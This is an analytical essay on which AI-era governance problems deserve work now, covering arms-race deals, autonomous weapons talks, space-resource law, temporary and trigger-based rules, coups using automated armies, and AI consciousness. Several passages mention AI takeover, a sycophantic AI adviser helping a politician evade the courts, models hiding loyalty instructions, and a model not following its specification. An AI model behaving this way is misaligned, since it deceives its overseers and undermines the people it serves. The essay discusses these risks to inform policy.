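A company that expects to have a model worth stealing in two years should start making its buildings, hardware and working habits secure now. It can postpone some of the software work for that model, but not the protection of any dangerous models it already has.

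## Opportunities that close before better-equipped actors arrive

A technical problem can wait if AI will later be good at the research and the answer will still arrive in time. With many political problems, having the answer isn't enough. A superintelligence might work out the ideal treaty on drone armies, but by then the countries with the largest drone armies may have no interest in signing it.

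MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a sceptic who would still leave everything except alignment until later. The sceptic argues that other preparation would be pointless if superintelligence is misaligned and unnecessary if it is aligned.

The possibility of a takeover lowers the value of other preparation but doesn't remove it. Suppose a piece of work pays off only if AI doesn't take over. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 20% should count 80% of the work's value, while someone who puts it at 90% should count 10%. Even at 90%, the work may be worth doing if it is easy and hardly anyone else is doing it.

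The claim about aligned AI is harder to defend. It assumes that the other problems won't cause disaster before aligned superintelligence exists, that the remedies will still be available then, and that whoever controls the AI will want to use them.

### Why some chances don't last

Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, but AI that disrupts public debate may come before AI that can help govern it. If people respond to many persuasive falsehoods by distrusting everything AI writes, they may later ignore its good advice.

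Other problems arrive late but are best dealt with early, while people are still setting precedents. The internet still depends on technical standards and laws from its first decades, such as Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Governments now face similar choices about AI agents, including who pays when an agent causes harm. Once companies have built their products around one answer, anyone proposing a better one has to overcome their opposition.

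Some remedies are slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make negotiations much faster. People also need time to learn enough to make good decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening at ten times its real speed, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course. Leaders in such a crisis would have to rely mostly on what they already knew.

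The same delay applies to choosing leaders. Political terms last for years, and a company can take months or longer to replace its chief executive. If AI able to replace human AI researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, the American president elected in 2024 will be in office. Different leaders would use superintelligence for very different ends, and anyone who wants more responsible people in charge when it arrives has to start working on that before it is close.

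### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals can make some agreements only while they don't know who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise each other that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

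This is true if each extra share of the world is worth less than the one before. In a simple model of this, a country values a share of the world at the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The table compares a deal that splits the world 20/80 with a race in which the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning everything.

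| | Value without the deal | Value with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker country, before the race is decided | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Stronger country, before the race is decided | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Stronger country, after it has won | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both countries gain by agreeing beforehand. Afterwards, the winner would have to give up a fifth of what it holds and get nothing in return.

With these odds, both countries prefer any deal that gives the weaker one between 4% and 36%, so they don't have to find an exact split. But the opportunity shrinks during the race as it becomes less even, because the stronger country will give up less as its chance of winning rises. Once that chance passes 89%, the stronger country no longer gains from giving up 20%, and at 95% it would offer at most about 10%.

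The result depends on what the countries want. If a country valued every extra percentage point equally, it would gain nothing from the guarantee. If it mainly wanted to dominate the other, it might prefer the gamble. A leader might also believe that his own country is almost certain to win, whatever the real odds are.

Each country also has to believe the other's promise. If the weaker country would definitely keep its word after winning, it gains from the 20/80 deal as long as it sees at least a 31% chance that the stronger country would do the same. This calculation assumes that signing doesn't reduce the weaker country's chance of winning, so it makes an agreement look easier than it is. If the deal requires the weaker country to slow down or let in inspectors, that country needs much more confidence that the stronger one would keep its promise.

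MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to make, though they hope AI could help. For example, two countries might program their automated forces to obey a treaty in a way that each can verify. But the technology to do this may arrive only once one country is clearly ahead and has less reason to use it. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline, which is a much smaller commitment than a promise to share power.

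The argument also applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist restrictions.

### Autonomous weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that countries were already setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. These rules could affect the size of the drone armies countries build later, when AI and robots make production much cheaper. They estimate that enough beetle-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and add that a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against.

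Countries came close to missing this opportunity in November 2026. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva after more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Instead, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the members told a group of government experts to develop an international instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

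Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty.

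Work on limiting autonomous weapons shouldn't wait for better-equipped actors. The experts' deadline is already late 2028, and armed forces that spend the two years before then building their plans around these weapons will be more reluctant to give them up.

Some observers and former military officers think countries should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Those countries might find plenty of partners, since 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. No single country could stop the others from writing a treaty this way. A treaty without the main arms producers wouldn't restrict the most dangerous arsenals, at least at first, but it could establish a norm that those producers would later have to argue against.

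### Resources in space

Countries are writing some of the rules for space now. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. It has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no change, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think the next major agreement could still be in force during an intelligence explosion, when AI drives very fast technological progress. They expected new agreements by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants.

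They fear that the first country or company to exploit space on a large scale could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. First movers might have an even greater advantage beyond the Solar System. They estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Star systems might also be easy to defend, which would let whoever arrived first keep them indefinitely.

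Some countries have begun to fill the gaps in the 1967 treaty on their own. Luxembourg's 2017 law on space resources relies on the country's own interpretation of the treaty's ban on claiming territory. A UN official also named the United States, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil as countries developing or applying such laws, according to Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026).

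A UN working group, set up in 2022, is trying to agree on common principles. Its chairs' *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) puts disputed wording in square brackets, including the word "exclusively" in a phrase about using space for peaceful purposes. The group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September 2026, meet on 24 September and reach consensus by 2027, according to the transcript in *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (United Nations, 2026).

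These would be recommendations, so the treaty that MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped for looks less likely. One delegation told the same United Nations committee that the world needs no more binding agreements on the basic issues in space. But in October 2026, China published a position paper arguing that space law lags behind what countries are doing and that the UN should be the main place to govern space, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين تدعو إلى تعزيز الحوكمة الدولية للفضاء ومنع سباق التسلح خارج الأرض*.

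The UN also plans to hold a large space conference, UNISPACE IV, in 2027. In February 2026, the head of Thailand's space agency supported Italy's bid to host it but warned that the UN's cash shortage was affecting talks on space policy, according to MGR Online's *ไทยนำเวทีอวกาศโลก ประธาน STSC หนุนอิตาลีจัดมหกรรมอวกาศ UN ปี 2027*.

Diplomats should try now to include a clause that forbids missions to other star systems without wide international approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few countries would object, because hardly anyone is thinking about the issue. Deciding how to divide up the stars can wait for later people and AI systems, as long as nobody launches first. The rules for mining asteroids need more attention today, because companies want to start soon and because negotiators may later apply the same rules to much larger resources.

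### When early rules fix mistakes in place

The argument for acting early has a well-known difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote of new technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time a technology's harms are obvious, businesses and people's habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

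The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar point in the same year, writing that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it and lose that choice as they invest money and form habits around it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the passage.

Collingridge's dilemma is close to Ord's point about nearsightedness, but a wrong guess by lawmakers can do more damage than one by a researcher, who mostly wastes her own time. Everyone has to live with a bad rule, and people who benefit from it will defend it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of overreach. It also argues that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing legal systems already cover, which suggests that governments can often adapt an old law instead of guessing at a new one.

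Even the Outer Space Treaty's long life has a drawback, because a precedent that lasts 60 years preserves the mistakes in it for just as long. Countries negotiated the treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon, two years ahead of the first landing, and they now disagree about how it applies to mining.

Waiting has drawbacks too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many of the risks of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, became apparent only after companies had released it widely. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, and favoured governance that people could adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping rules flexible, and trying to predict early how a technology might affect society. Prediction has obvious limits (H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that would burn endlessly),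 so a lot depends on whether flexible rules work.

### Rules that expire

The simplest flexible rule is a temporary one. Suppose a good rule does one unit of good per decade and a bad rule does one unit of harm. Lawmakers who act now have a 60% chance of getting the rule right. If they wait ten years, their chance of getting it right rises to 90%, but they have only a 60% chance of still being able to pass it. The table shows the expected value of several choices over two decades.

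| Choice | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Wait ten years | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ten-year rule, usually renewed if it is good | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Ten-year rule, rarely renewed | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The third row assumes that lawmakers renew 90% of good rules and 20% of bad ones. This makes acting now better than waiting, even though the rule is no more likely to be right. The last row assumes that lawmakers renew only 20% of rules, good or bad, because a few opponents can usually block renewal.

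Temporary rules therefore work well where lawmakers can judge the results and act on them, such as for the technical details of how companies test AI agents, but badly in bodies that need consensus. If countries agreed to a ten-year ban on some autonomous weapons, one country could end it by refusing to renew it.

A review date has the opposite weakness. The rule stays in force unless the members agree to change it, so a single country can keep a bad rule in place. Negotiators have to decide whether that would be worse than losing a good rule. For a ban on launching probes to other stars, an unnecessary delay of a few decades would do little harm compared with an irreversible race, so the ban should stay in force until countries agree to lift it.

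An expiry date would also defeat the purpose of an agreement to share power. The United States and China might sign one in 2027 because neither knows who will win, but if it expired in 2032, the winner could let it lapse. Such an agreement has to be hard to leave when one party most wants to leave it. The parties could still review the terms for dividing the benefits or inspecting each other's forces.

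### Rules that wait for a trigger

People could also agree now on a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on taking resources in space could start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's, or once an intelligence explosion begins. They also propose defining the start of an intelligence explosion in advance, for example as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

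Until then, the rule requires little beyond checking whether the event has happened. Governments that think an intelligence explosion is science fiction may therefore be willing to sign. They can also agree to it before anyone knows which country or company the rule will restrict.

But people have to agree on whether the triggering event has happened, and evidence from 2026 suggests this would be difficult. OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, completed nearly half of shorter research tasks in October but only about a third of longer ones. AI could therefore look close to the trigger or far from it depending on which tasks count. Anthropic's two November statements about its own threshold also differed depending on whether the company was assessing one model or its overall progress.

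Companies and governments will dispute such measurements more strongly when the results restrict them. An outside body could settle these disputes, but others would have to trust its decision, which is hard when a company redacts as much of the evidence as Anthropic did from METR's assessment.

The trigger also has to come early enough for safeguards to be in place when AI's contribution to research reaches a dangerous level. If that contribution doubles every four months and officials take six months to confirm the event and respond, it will have grown 2.8 times by the time they act, so they would need a trigger at about 35% of the dangerous level. A trigger this low is more likely to cause a false alarm, so the first response should be something governments can reverse, such as extra inspections.

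### Preventing a seizure of power

A small group that used AI to seize a government would probably do so before anyone had superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a takeover would come earlier than one by AI alone, because a takeover would be easier with the help of people who already have power.

Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army might not refuse. If a government wants its military AI to disobey an illegal order to attack the legislature, it must set that requirement before it gives the AI control of weapons. Later actors might design a better safeguard, but they may have no way to impose it on whoever commands the army.

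MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip factories across several democracies, and keeping powerful AI available to many parties. Such wide access can conflict with safety. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models, for example, keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals but leaves the best models with fewer people. A company in that position could let outside evaluators watch how its leaders and staff use the models.

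AI researchers could help prevent a seizure of power by agreeing as a group not to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Their threat to leave matters only while companies need them, and AI agents are already taking over more of their tasks. This may be the first of the measures against a seizure of power to become unavailable.

Work on this problem should therefore start now, and most of the safeguards shouldn't have an expiry date. Governments can review details such as which officials must approve the use of an automated weapon, but a basic rule that no single person may control the whole force is most useful if it is hard to repeal.

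### AI systems that might be conscious

Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can feel anything, and researchers don't agree on how to find out. Waiting for an answer before making rules could be a serious mistake. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how prepared countries are for AI that can feel, treats this problem as an example of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clear only after it has become hard to change. By the time proof arrives, if it ever does, businesses may already depend on enormous numbers of such systems.

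MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this possibility to factory farming, in which people breed chickens to grow quickly and the birds have no say. AI companies will have similar incentives. Some will want chatbots that act as if they have feelings, because users like such chatbots. Companies may also train models to deny being conscious or to say they enjoy serving people, whether or not these claims are true. This would make the question harder to settle later, because nobody could rely on what the models said about themselves.

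Giving AI systems too many rights could also be hard to undo. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would soon control elections. Giving AI systems money and legal rights could make a takeover easier, although it might also give them less reason to attempt one.

This is a case for doing research now and for adopting protections that people can withdraw. Companies could, for instance, let a model end an abusive conversation, and remove the feature if it turned out to be pointless or harmful. Governments should wait until they know much more before deciding whether AI systems can vote or own property.

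The most cautious proposal, from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, is to ban research aimed at creating artificial consciousness until 2050. A ban would give people time to learn more, but it would be hard to enforce while nobody can tell which research leads to consciousness. It would also end in 2050 whether or not anyone had solved the problem.

### The character of AI advisers

Leaders may soon rely on AI for advice about all these problems. Two equally capable AI advisers could push them towards very different decisions. One might flatter a politician and help her get around the courts, while the other would refuse to help her do that and might point out the flaws in her plans.

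Companies influence this through model specifications, documents that set out how their AI should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to use them to settle difficult cases in advance. Suppose an AI is told to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The company has to decide how confident the AI must be that the order is illegal before it refuses. The company can decide this calmly now, but during a constitutional crisis the president might press it for a particular answer.

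A specification of good character also helps only if the model follows it, and after OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, we can't assume it will.

Most of an AI adviser's character is easier to correct than a treaty, because companies can revise it with each new model. For example, they can experiment with how often it disagrees with users and change this later. It is more urgent to settle whether an AI will help someone seize power or conceal instructions that make it loyal to one person, because if someone does seize power, the people who would have corrected the AI's specification may no longer be in charge.

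### Problems to leave for later

Advanced nanotechnology is one of two problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave to better-equipped actors. It would involve machines that could build almost any stable structure atom by atom. These machines might make medicines and computer chips, but also weapons, including bacteria that the immune system could hardly fight because they are made of mirror-image molecules.

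They would also leave work on the risks of technology that shapes human preferences for later. A religious believer, for example, might use advances in neuroscience to make it much harder for himself or his children to lose their faith. Governments would eventually have to decide whether to allow this, but they don't yet know what the technology would do or how it would work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both to arrive late in the period of rapid progress, when AI could help people prepare. No important opportunity seems to close before then. Rules written today would also be especially prone to Collingridge's problem, because nobody has a working version of either to study.

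They still want a few people to become experts, because these technologies could affect problems that can't wait. A weapons treaty that relies on inspecting factories would stop working if a small machine could make the same weapons in a basement. An agreement between two governments might not last if one could alter its citizens' attitudes towards the other. Specialists could warn negotiators about such weaknesses while the treaties were still being drafted.

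A few specialists could also watch for signs that nanotechnology is arriving early, much as Hanson suggested for AI. Synthetic biologists are already learning to engineer parts of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, which is one possible route to nanotechnology. Employing specialists to follow that work would cost very little, and they could tell everyone else when to start working on the risk.
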